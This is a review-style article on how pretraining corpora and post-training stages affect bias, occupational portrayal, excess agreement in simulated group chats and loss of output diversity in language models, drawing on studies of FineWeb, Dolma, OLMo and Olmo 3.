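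Developers often use another language model for automated judgements. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes how the makers of FineWeb-Edu had Llama 3 70B label pages for educational value and trained a small program on the labels. It also describes a method that scores text for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Of the 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to mainstream White English. The tweet classifier identified 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu as African American Language.

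It is less clear whether filters also favour prestigious people. Lucy and colleagues found that five quality filters gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was weak, and subject matter had a stronger influence. When a filter modelled on GPT-3's discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents, though neither group is poor. Filters also tended to keep more pages by individuals than by organisations, which the researchers had not expected.

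These studies mostly measure whose writing the filters keep, rather than who appears in it. A farm labourer's own account, written in dialect and without punctuation, might be filtered out, while a newspaper feature about the same labourer would easily pass all these filters.

### Descriptions by outsiders

When a group's own writing is scarce, a model learns about the group largely from what other people write. Native speakers working with Deas and colleagues judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these texts did not look human-written, and others were corporate social media posts that imitated the dialect to sell something. The speakers also rated about a quarter of the texts in the filtered corpus as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed with each other on these ratings no better than chance.

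In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models describe identity groups as outsiders imagine them. They argue that web pages seldom state the author's identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" is more likely to introduce text *about* blind people than text *by* them. A model prompted with that phrase should therefore write what sighted people imagine about blindness.

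Wang and colleagues studied 16 identities in the United States with 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers told four models from 2023 to speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 answers per question. They then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations.

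The four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question of what it is like to have that identity in American society. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each group, and the models were closer to outsiders in 15 for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. One model, answering as a person with impaired vision, apologized for being unable to see the Mexican border before giving its views on immigration. The effect disappeared on tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers.

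The result for White people fits the web-text argument well. They have plenty of opportunities to publish but rarely call themselves White, so the label mostly occurs in text by others. A second test also supports the argument. When the prompt gave a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, presumably because names accompany people's own writing more often than racial labels do. However, post-training could also teach a model to respond to identity labels in a cautious, formulaic way, and Wang and colleagues could not rule this out because they tested no base model.

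Wang and colleagues also found *flattening*, meaning that nearly every model gave less varied answers than the human members of nearly every group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five answer categories in 100 attempts. Raising the temperature did not fix this, and by 1.4 GPT-4 produced nonsense. They attribute flattening to the cross-entropy training objective, which they say rewards the likelier output and discourages a range of answers.

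This part of the argument is weak. If a share $q_i$ of the relevant text contains portrayal $i$, and the model gives it probability $p_i$, pretraining minimises

$$L=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$$

The loss is lowest when $p_i=q_i$, where the model matches the text. Suppose 70% of texts about a group portray hardship and 30% portray contentment. A model that reproduces this split has a loss of 0.61, while one that portrays hardship 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39. The objective therefore penalises flattening, at least when researchers sample at a temperature of 1, as Wang and colleagues did in their main runs. Some flattening could come from the corpus itself, if outsiders' descriptions of a group vary less than its members' own. But for the two GPT models, Wang and colleagues suggest that alignment is the likely reason.

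Their fourth model, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, is the best evidence against alignment being the only cause. Its developer had removed moralising answers from the fine-tuning examples, but the model still gave flatter answers than people did. It had still gone through supervised fine-tuning, though, which can narrow a model's answers by itself.

### Gender and occupation from Dolma to OLMo

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) come closer to tracing a skew from text to chatbot, because they had access to the training text. They studied OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, and Dolma, the open corpus it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words, such as "she" or "uncle", that shared a sentence with the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, with homemaker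 the highest at 84.8% female. Overall, women's share was lower in Dolma than in American labour statistics.

They then generated over three million texts with three versions of the model: the base model, the model after SFT, and the Instruct version, which had SFT followed by DPO. They classified a text as female or male only if all its gendered words matched that gender, and discarded the rest. For each occupation they subtracted women's share in Dolma from women's share in the output, so a positive number means a higher share of women than in the corpus. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

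| Sector | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| *All occupations* | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model's gender balance across occupations closely followed the corpus's, but with even fewer women. Post-training more than reversed this shortage. Thaler and colleagues report that the SFT version came closer to the real workforce, while the Instruct version overrepresented women in most occupations. Some of the original pattern remained, since women's share rose much less in construction and repair than in science.

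Thaler and colleagues also measured how far each occupation was from an even split between women and men. The average distance was 0.25 in Dolma, 0.35 for the base model, 0.21 after SFT and 0.25 for Instruct. Instruct is as lopsided as the corpus on average, but largely in the opposite direction, a reversal that this score alone would have hidden. Healthcare support workers, for instance, were almost evenly split in Dolma and overwhelmingly women in Instruct's output.

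The three steps are not equally well established. The base model's exaggeration may partly be an artefact of counting. Thaler and colleagues counted individual words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and they discarded texts with both male and female words, which inflates the majority's share. In an extreme case, if every text had three gendered words and each was independently male 70% of the time, 93% of the remaining texts would be male. The distortion would be smaller in real texts, where pronouns tend to refer to the same person, but even a smaller distortion could matter because the gap is only 8.5 percentage points.

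Some of the 19-point jump from the base model to the SFT version could come from the wording of the prompts. The base model received openings to continue, such as "The plumber went to", while the tuned models received requests to describe a specific person. The SFT and Instruct versions shared the same prompts, so the further rise of nearly 17 points between them is good evidence that preference training had an effect.

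Simple imitation doesn't explain that rise or the female majority in the sciences, because 61% of the gendered associations in the SFT examples were male. In the preference data, even the preferred answers leaned male, but less than the rejected ones, with an average imbalance of 12.8% versus 20.4%. DPO trains on that contrast, so even a modest difference can push a model well past the balance of either set.

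The corpus explanation accounts for the base model's gender skew but predicts the wrong direction for the finished chatbot's. It may do better for other traits. This experiment did not cover wealth, class or conflict, and developers have paid far more attention to gender stereotypes than to how rarely models depict farm labourers.

### Correlation and cause

If a model shares a bias with its training corpus, the corpus may not be the cause. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model built on C4 associated Jewish people with positive descriptions more often than it did Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". They say they had not shown a causal link. The model had further training after C4, and a corpus this large contains so many patterns that some will match any given bias.

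Changing the text and training again would give better evidence. Kamath and colleagues did something like this when they fine-tuned models on captions that supplied the missing information, which improved the models' reasoning about images. Retraining a large language model on an altered corpus is much more expensive, so *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes very small models as an affordable substitute. Men outnumber women in the corpora it examines, and the models trained on them also have a male skew, consistent with Thaler and colleagues' result for the base model.

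### Chatbot text in base models

Base models have never shown exactly what human writing alone would produce, although comparisons with them assume that they do. The largest single source in C4 was a patent website that publishes machine translations, and up to about a tenth of its patents in the corpus may have been machine-translated. C4 predates ChatGPT by more than three years, but recent corpora can include text from chatbots that had already been through alignment training, and a base model trained on that text may acquire the chatbots' tendencies.

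Some of this is deliberate, as with the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining. Several corpora also use models to choose the text. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), GPT-4o mini labelled low-quality lines of web pages, and a smaller program learned to remove similar lines from the rest. Models trained on the filtered text did better on a standard test with up to 25% less data, so developers have a good reason to adopt such methods. Filtering human text this way adds no chatbot-written characters, but it may affect which human-written ones remain. None of these works measures that effect, or how much of a recent corpus chatbots wrote.

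Even a small amount could matter, depending on the prompt. Suppose chatbots wrote 2% of the documents in a corpus, and their documents are 50 times as likely as others to contain a request such as "Describe a person who works as a plumber". The probability that a document containing such a request came from a chatbot is then

$$\frac{0.02\times 50}{0.02\times 50+0.98}\approx 0.51$$

A base model that has learned the corpus well would answer the request like a chatbot about half the time. If professionals make up 30% of the characters in human text and 60% of those in chatbot text, they would make up about 45% of the base model's characters. A researcher who compared the base model with a finished chatbot at 60% would attribute 15 percentage points to post-training instead of 30, and would wrongly attribute the other 15 to human writing.

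Prompting the base model with text that chatbots rarely write, such as a passage from the middle of a novel, would largely avoid the problem. But if the chatbot received ordinary requests instead, the two models' prompts would differ, which also complicates Thaler and colleagues' comparison. Giving both models the same story passage to continue would avoid both difficulties, though people seldom use chatbots that way. Researchers could also use a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT, which would be a cleaner baseline but a much weaker writer than current models.

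## Simulated chatrooms with too much agreement and too many professionals

The suburban marketing coordinator is one of about 13,000 characters that models generated for Bian and colleagues. The researchers put such characters into simulated group chats and concluded that the chats depict a "Utopian" society, in which agreeable people with good jobs repeat one another. This description implies both idealisation and a lack of diversity, which they attribute partly to pretraining text and partly to alignment.

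The study covered eight models: three from OpenAI, three from Meta's Llama family and two from DeepSeek. Two of them, o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner, are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. In each conversation, a single model played every participant. Half of the conversations used characters the model had invented, and the other half used characters from PersonaChat, a dataset of self-descriptions and chats by crowd workers. Groups had two to eight members and discussed one of 50 topics, 30 of which were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. Members took turns in a fixed order, and each could add two or three sentences or stay silent. There were 4,400 conversations in total, including some with extra groups of up to 32 members for Llama 3.1 8B.

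For comparison, Bian and colleagues used two datasets of chats between pairs of paid workers. In PersonaChat, the partners play assigned characters and get to know each other. In TopicalChat, they discuss encyclopedia passages, newspaper articles and fun facts. The researchers compared word use, emotional tone, similarity between messages and the persistence of early keywords. For their fifth measure, the characters' occupations, they used a labour-market benchmark instead.

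### The invented participants

| Occupations | World's workers | Invented characters, by model | Mentions in Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

About eight of the 1,100 characters DeepSeek Chat invented were farm workers or elementary workers, a category that includes cleaners, labourers and street vendors. A group that matched the world's labour market would include about 440. Another language model sorted the characters into occupations, and its labels matched manual labels in 83 of 100 cases, so classification errors can't account for a gap this large.

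Geography may explain some of it. The one full cast that Bian and colleagues print consists of a teacher, a nurse, a shop's assistant manager, an assembly-line technician and a retired medical receptionist, all living in the United States, although the prompt didn't mention a country. Farmers make up a much smaller share of workers in America than worldwide, so a model that sets every story in America will include too few farmers even if it depicts American jobs accurately. That still fails to follow "real social distribution patterns", but it is a different error from giving too many characters professional jobs. Both probably occur, since 62% would be too many professionals for any country.

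### The conversations

The same five characters, played by o3, discuss whether scientists should clone extinct animals. All five begin by saying that living species should come first. They soon agree on a pilot project for turtles in Illinois and spend the last ten turns planning a Saturday of volunteer work with shovels, snacks and salsa music. The characters live in five different states (Georgia, Illinois, Washington, Ohio and Florida), but none of them mentions this.

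Across all the conversations, the models' messages scored as more positive than people's on VADER, a dictionary-based sentiment program, and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. Consecutive messages were closer in meaning than in the human chats, and they grew more alike as a conversation went on. Subjects raised in the first seven turns also kept more of their influence than in the human chats.

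The two reasoning models were less positive than the other six, and o3's sentiment was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people in TopicalChat. But o3 also wrote the turtle conversation, so a model can match people's sentiment scores and still write conversations with an implausible lack of conflict.

The sentiment result has another weakness. VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a message to get a total $x$, and its standard overall score is

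$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+15}}$$

A message with one word rated +2 scores 0.46, and a message with three such words scores 0.84, even if the longer message is no more cheerful per word. The simulated characters had to write two or three sentences at a time, while people in a chat often write one. Bian and colleagues' word counts give some reason to suspect that length affected the scores, because people used emotional words at a higher rate than the models did.

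The shortage of disagreement words is better evidence of too much harmony, because it is measured as a rate and does not grow with length. It is also more surprising, and so more convincing, because most of the simulated groups were given a debate question, while the people were chatting about fun facts or invented hobbies and had little to disagree about. However, Bian and colleagues report this result only for all the models combined, and their limits on conversation length imply that about a third of the messages came from Llama 3.1 8B.

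The mismatch in topics may, however, explain part of the gap between models and people in how similar their messages are. People who are getting acquainted change the subject often, while a debate question keeps everyone on one subject. Of the three kinds of topic, debates produced the most similar messages.

Llama 3.1 8B characters sounded more alike once a group had more than four members, and more positive once it had more than five. Bian and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber. But they also let larger groups talk for longer, from 30 messages for groups of up to five to 150 messages for a group of 32. Messages became more alike as conversations went on, so conversation length could be responsible instead of group size. Both human datasets contain only conversations between two people, so the experiment can't show whether people would also become more agreeable in larger groups.

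### What the book counts can explain

Bian and colleagues use Google Books as a stand-in for the text that models learn from. Professionals and managers account for almost two thirds of the occupations mentioned in books, so a model that reproduced those proportions would invent many professionals and managers even without alignment training. It would also leave out farm and elementary workers almost entirely, as these models do.

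However, books are a loose proxy for pretraining data, because web pages make up much of a typical corpus and no developer has said that its corpus mentions occupations in the same proportions as Google Books. Counting mentions is also different from counting characters. "Ask your doctor" counts as a mention of a professional, while a novel about a family that picks fruit may never use a job title from the official list. The count therefore measures only the job titles authors use, and these are only part of what a model learns about who works where.

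The differences between models are even harder for this argument to explain. DeepSeek Reasoner made 26.6% of its characters professionals and Llama 4 made 62.2%, though both presumably learned from much of the same public text. Something besides a general bias in books must have caused this gap, perhaps the exact mix of text, the post-training, or how literally each model interpreted the request for a realistic distribution. InstructGPT, the oldest model and, according to Bian and colleagues, the least aligned with human values, generated the most farm and elementary workers. This is only weak evidence that alignment training contributes, because the models differ in many other ways.

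The corpus argument also explains the excess of professionals much better than the excess of agreement, because reporting bias makes both conflict and prestigious jobs overrepresented in text. A model that copied such text could put too many professionals in a chatroom, but they would not necessarily always agree.

### What the preference data can explain

Bian and colleagues connect the tone to *social desirability bias*, people's tendency to present themselves in socially acceptable ways, for instance by claiming to give more to charity than they do. A model could pick up this bias from pretraining text, since people present themselves favorably in what they publish, or from alignment training, since raters may reward pleasant answers. The term describes the chats well, but it is consistent with either explanation.

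To test the second route, the researchers looked at PRISM and UltraFeedback, two large collections of rated chatbot answers. They called an answer "preferred" if its rating was above the middle of the scale. Preferred answers were more positive in both collections, with a larger gap in PRISM, and were also closer in meaning to the request. This is early evidence that raters favour pleasant portrayals, which the mathematics of preference training alone can't establish.

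The evidence is not yet good enough to show that they do, for four reasons:

- Preference training contrasts answers to the *same* request, but Bian and colleagues pooled the answers to all requests. If answers about massacres tend to get lower ratings than answers about birthday parties, preferred answers will look more cheerful even if no rater ever chose the more cheerful of two answers.
- AI models produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so only PRISM can show what people like.
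- The raters were judging how a chatbot answered a user. Someone may want a courteous assistant and still enjoy a story full of quarrels. Nothing in this analysis shows that raters penalise disagreement between fictional characters.
- An answer that is close in meaning to a request has usually stayed on the subject. Repeating what another speaker has just said is a different habit, and the rating data don't measure it.

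Comparing the two DeepSeek models is more informative about tone. DeepSeek built its first reasoning model on the same base model as its chat model, so their shared pretraining data can't explain why the reasoning model's messages were less positive. The difference must come from post-training or from the reasoning the model writes before each message. Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning models think more deeply instead of trying to please. But these models also go through alignment training, so their less positive tone doesn't show that they had less of it.

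Bian and colleagues did not test a base model, which would have been the obvious control. They describe some of their models as "unaligned", but all eight had been through some post-training. Their evidence, which they acknowledge is correlational, makes it plausible that the surplus of professionals comes from books and the positive tone from rater preferences, but it does not establish either.

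### Real meetings and Reddit threads

Later studies used people who had something to argue about instead of polite crowd workers. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) used 300 excerpts from business, academic and government meetings and from public debates. They gave a model the preceding 30 turns, had it write the next 30, and compared these with what the people had said. This removes the mismatch in topics. Another model rated how collaborative each conversation was from 1 to 10, and its ratings matched human raters' about as well as the humans' matched one another's. The real conversations averaged 5.7.

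| | Written one turn at a time | Written 30 turns at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt listing uncooperative behaviours | 1.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4.1, after SFT on human conversations | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.1, ordinary prompt | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.1, prompt listing uncooperative behaviours | 4.5 | 9.3 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models' simulated participants were far too cooperative, even when the models were given 30 turns of real human conversation first. Claude Opus 4 scored 9.9. The second prompt described interruptions, evasive answers and other faults, and asked for them only as often as they occurred in the preceding turns. With this prompt, GPT-4.1's participants became far more obstructive than real people. The models can evidently write difficult people, but asking for a realistic level of difficulty did not produce one.

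SFT on real conversations brought GPT-4.1's cooperation score exactly to the human average when it wrote one turn at a time. However, Kamoi and colleagues found that the conversations were still unrealistic because speakers kept repeating phrases like "Exactly" and "That's right". Even so, the result shows that a change in post-training alone can remove most of the excess cooperation from the score.

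On Reddit, a newer model's comments also still differ from people's. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had GPT-5.2 agents add 15 comments to each of 120 threads from before ChatGPT. The agents were more positive and less toxic than the original commenters. The average similarity between two comments was 0.225 for people and 0.541 for agents without a persona. Personas modelled on real users' writing styles lowered the agents' average to 0.458, closing only about a quarter of the gap.

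A more representative set of personas may not help much. When Chakraborty and colleagues chose female personas 80% of the time in technology threads, the agents talked more about usability and caregiving, but the discussions did not become broader overall. Similarly, adding farm labourers to a chatroom might correct the mix of occupations without reducing the excessive agreement.

Researchers commonly find too little variety in social simulations more generally, but they often fail to check for it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fewer than half explicitly measured how much behaviour varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among people.

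### How much depends on the set-up

Bian and colleagues' participants may have agreed partly because they were all the same model. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examines committees of models that debate questions and rate how much they agree with one another's contributions. Without instructions about tone, members strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of the contributions, depending on the committee. Hostile instructions lowered this to 9.5% to 19.3%. Under those instructions, copies of the same model mostly moved to mild agreement and disagreed in only about a tenth of their replies, while members from different model families mildly disagreed in about 40%. Strong disagreement occurred in 9 of 7,797 replies.

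More elaborate instructions can make a simulated discussion look much more human. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real Reddit threads on 12 measures, including politeness, disagreement and similarity between comments. A simulation passed a measure if two statistical tests could not distinguish it from real threads. Two existing simulators passed at most 17% of the measures in any subject area. Yu and colleagues' own method plans what each comment should contribute before writing the comments. It passed 58% to 100% of the measures with two recent models, but only 17% to 42% with the older GPT-4o mini.

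This supports the prompt explanation, because the models were the same and only the procedure changed. But the procedure supplies much of the realism. The planner reads a real thread on the subject and copies its reply structure, and the method then combines the best parts of up to three drafts, judged by the same kinds of measures as the test. With a single draft, the two recent models passed only 25% to 67%. Politeness and disagreement remained among the hardest features to match, so they appear harder to fix than repetition.

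Simulated users can be hostile, and in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) their toxicity spread between threads. Less agreeable characters were more toxic, as in real Reddit data, but the correlation was stronger (−0.32 instead of −0.18). The simulation may have exaggerated the link between personality and behaviour, which would make its unpleasant users more stereotypical than real ones.

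Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides mixed evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues found it even more positive and less toxic than their own simulation, although its mixture of models produced a broader range of ideas. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts there attracted many more replies than other posts, but that most of the replies were neutral. *Form Without Function* (2026) classified 27.6% of Moltbook's content as toxic, manipulative or malicious, with ten authors responsible for a fifth of it. These findings are compatible, because a network can be positive on average and still have a toxic minority. They show that conversations among AI agents are not always harmonious. But they are weak evidence about the effects of training, because researchers did not control which models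 took part or what instructions they had.

### A partial test with base models

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the base-model evidence that Bian and colleagues lack. The researchers had nine open models, four of them base models, write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then used a classifier to tell these replies from real ones. With the initial prompts, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Base models were the hardest to detect, and generally remained so after the researchers improved the prompts. This fits with *SimBench* (2025), which found that base models predict survey answers better on questions where people disagree than on questions where they agree, while the opposite holds for instruction-tuned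 models.

Emotional tone did not follow the same pattern. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was hard to detect, yet it was among the models that differed from people on the most categories of topical and emotional vocabulary. Across the nine models, positive emotion, affection and optimism were among the categories that differed most consistently. A base model can therefore sound more human overall and still express emotion differently from people, which is evidence against attributing the whole problem of tone to alignment training.

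This is less awkward than it seems, for two reasons. The vocabulary tests show that the models differed from people, but a base model could fail them by being either too gloomy or too cheerful. The prompts also included user descriptions written by GPT-4o, and a base model continuing that text may adopt some of GPT-4o's tone. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that Pagan and colleagues tested in matching base and instruction-tuned versions, and even that comparison covers all of post-training rather than alignment training alone.

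## Olmo 3: measuring the loss of variety at each training stage

Researchers have blamed almost every stage of post-training for the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both within one prompt and across prompts, but Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference on ordinary instructions. Karouzos and colleagues list three later studies that blame different stages: DPO for narratives (Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), the reward step for creative tasks (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) and SFT for reasoning (Dang and colleagues, 2025). All of these findings may be right for the tasks studied, but according to Karouzos and colleagues, none of the studies separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

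Separating the two requires copies of the model from before and after each stage, along with the training data, and few developers release either. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds that modern post-training often interleaves its stages, in which case no clean copy from "before DPO" exists. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 in full, so researchers can find the stage where variety fell and examine the data used in it. They can also check whether the test questions appeared in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues found essentially no overlap for story prompts and contested topics, but up to 30% for one set of programming problems.

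### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. All descend from one base model, by three routes:

- *Think* went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then RLVR.
- *Instruct* went through the same three stages. Its SFT data were about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from several sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
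- *RL-Zero* skipped SFT and DPO. Its six versions had reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Each model produced 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. The tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, everyday instructions, stories and contested topics. The researchers deleted Think's reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers.

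They used four measures. Semantic diversity is the average distance between embeddings. Lexical diversity counts distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. For logical diversity, a classifier judges whether pairs of outputs agree or contradict each other; a score of 1 is neutral and anything higher means that contradictions outweigh agreement. The fourth, the Vendi Score, estimates how many really different outputs the 16 contain:

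$$V=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the 16-by-16 table of similarities, divided by 16. If the outputs formed four equal groups, with outputs identical within a group and unrelated across groups, the score would be 4. The score uses the same similarities as semantic diversity, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

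### Where the variety goes

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity.

| Tasks | Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Contested topics | Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| Stories | Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
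| | Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |

Think lost little variety during DPO, partly because it had little left by then. But DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth for Think compared with more than a third for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety depends on the data as well as the training method, since the same three stages produced different patterns with different data. They suspect that Think's two teachers, which had related training, supplied too narrow a range of examples, and they advise developers who value variety to draw on more sources. They also note that variety ends at about the same level on both routes, so the data seem to affect when and how sharply it falls more than how far it falls.

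Instruct's SFT result is seriously confounded because its SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Instruct's average fell from 100% to 38% after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after its own SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% at the end. The −38 in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT.

This partly strengthens the case that the data affects variety, because the same method lowered variety with one dataset and raised it with another. But retraining a model that has already lost variety may work differently from training a fresh one, and the two datasets differ in far more than the number of teachers. Training the base model separately on each dataset would be a much cleaner comparison.

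The rebound was also weak on stories and contested topics, the tasks closest to depictions of people. The second round of SFT, which used broader data, raised semantic diversity from 0.240 to 0.276 on stories, against 0.540 for the base model, and from 0.100 to 0.141 on contested topics, against 0.408. That is only about an eighth of what Think's SFT had removed. On both tasks, SFT accounts for most of the loss on either route. The rebound was larger on one set of news summaries, where diversity rose from 0.090 to 0.282, against 0.451 for the base model.

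RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, 95% on contested topics and all of it on stories. None of its rewards concerned storytelling, and training seems to have barely affected how the model writes stories, since a language model acting as judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time. Diversity did narrow somewhat where rewards applied to the task. The versions with rewards for code kept 90% of their variety on code, while the version with general rewards kept all of it. On one set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in the RLVR stage alone. RL-Zero's results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, or how RLHF would affect stories if it rewarded them directly.

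The DPO results also can't show what happens to variety when people choose the answers they like. Olmo 3's preference data consist largely of pairs that contrast a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, plus some GPT-judged pairs for Instruct, so the experiment can only show how DPO on this kind of data affects variety.

### Better stories, and fewer kinds of them

Before post-training, 16 stories written from one prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, as measured by the Vendi Score. After post-training, the score was 2.6 on both routes. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the final models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues treat these judgements as supplementary because automated judges have known weaknesses with creative work, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Some of the base model's stories may also have differed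 mainly because it rambled.

Lexical diversity increased. On stories, it rose from 0.23 to about 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned models told more similar stories in more varied wording, so a researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training had made the models more varied.

On contested topics, the effective number of different answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6 on both the Think and Instruct routes, and the judge preferred the final answers more than 90% of the time. On the logical measure, Think scored 1.04, close to the base model's 1.09, while Instruct fell to 0.95, which means its answers agreed with one another slightly more than they conflicted. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of positions or just inconsistency.

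### Removing wrong answers

Some loss of variety is an improvement. If a model solves a problem correctly half the time and makes a different mistake each other time, training it to be right will make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They compute semantic diversity twice, once over all the outputs ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones only ($D_c$), and ask how much of the fall remains among correct answers:

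$$\text{real narrowing}=\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

The reported share is 83% for instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. The exact figures are uncertain, because applying the formula to the reported average scores for Think gives about 70% for the school mathematics problems and 65% for the programming set reported at 38%. Constrained instructions are still highest and the other programming set lowest. Also, a prompt counts only if the model solved it at least twice, so the correct answers come from different problems for each model, and the base model's presumably come mostly from easier ones.

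No such calculation is possible for fictional people, because descriptions of them can't be incorrect. The nearest equivalent is to discard badly written stories before measuring variety, and a fair test would do this. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues (2025) that found more variety among the high-quality outputs of preference-tuned models than the overall loss of variety would suggest.

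### The same stage in other models

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also points to SFT as the stage where the most variety is lost. It tracked OLMo 2 7B, from the previous generation, using a score for how unpredictable each response remains to a base model given the other responses. On one set of prompts, the score fell from 0.481 before SFT to 0.329 after it, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. The score also penalises incoherent text, so rambling by OLMo 2's base model is less likely to explain this drop.

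Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured variety without embeddings by asking models for single words, as in "Name a tree." For each of 96 categories, the reference is the most common answer among 105 models. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave that answer 23% of the time. The share rose to 54% after SFT and hardly changed afterwards. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer questions, so Parikh also compared the probabilities that models assigned to about six leading candidates per category. The base models Parikh tested already gave the common answer the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not raise that share.

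The base model already tended to answer "oak", and SFT made that answer much more consistent. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) similarly concludes that SFT reveals and amplifies a convergence already present. This gives some support to the corpus explanation. However, the common answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories, so models are not simply repeating the most common words in their training text. Olmo 3's base model had also already been trained on instruction data during midtraining, so its tendencies do not necessarily come from human writing.

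DPO seems to have more effect on how much different models resemble one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, another open family, at matching stages. The distance between their outputs fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Measurements within a single model don't capture this kind of loss, but a user who consults two chatbots for a second opinion would notice it.

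The pattern doesn't always hold. In Parikh's test, Tülu 3 moved slightly away from the common answers after SFT. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the number of plausible continuations at each step of a story and concluded that the effect of each stage depends on the training recipe and model size.

### Can a different format bring the variety back?

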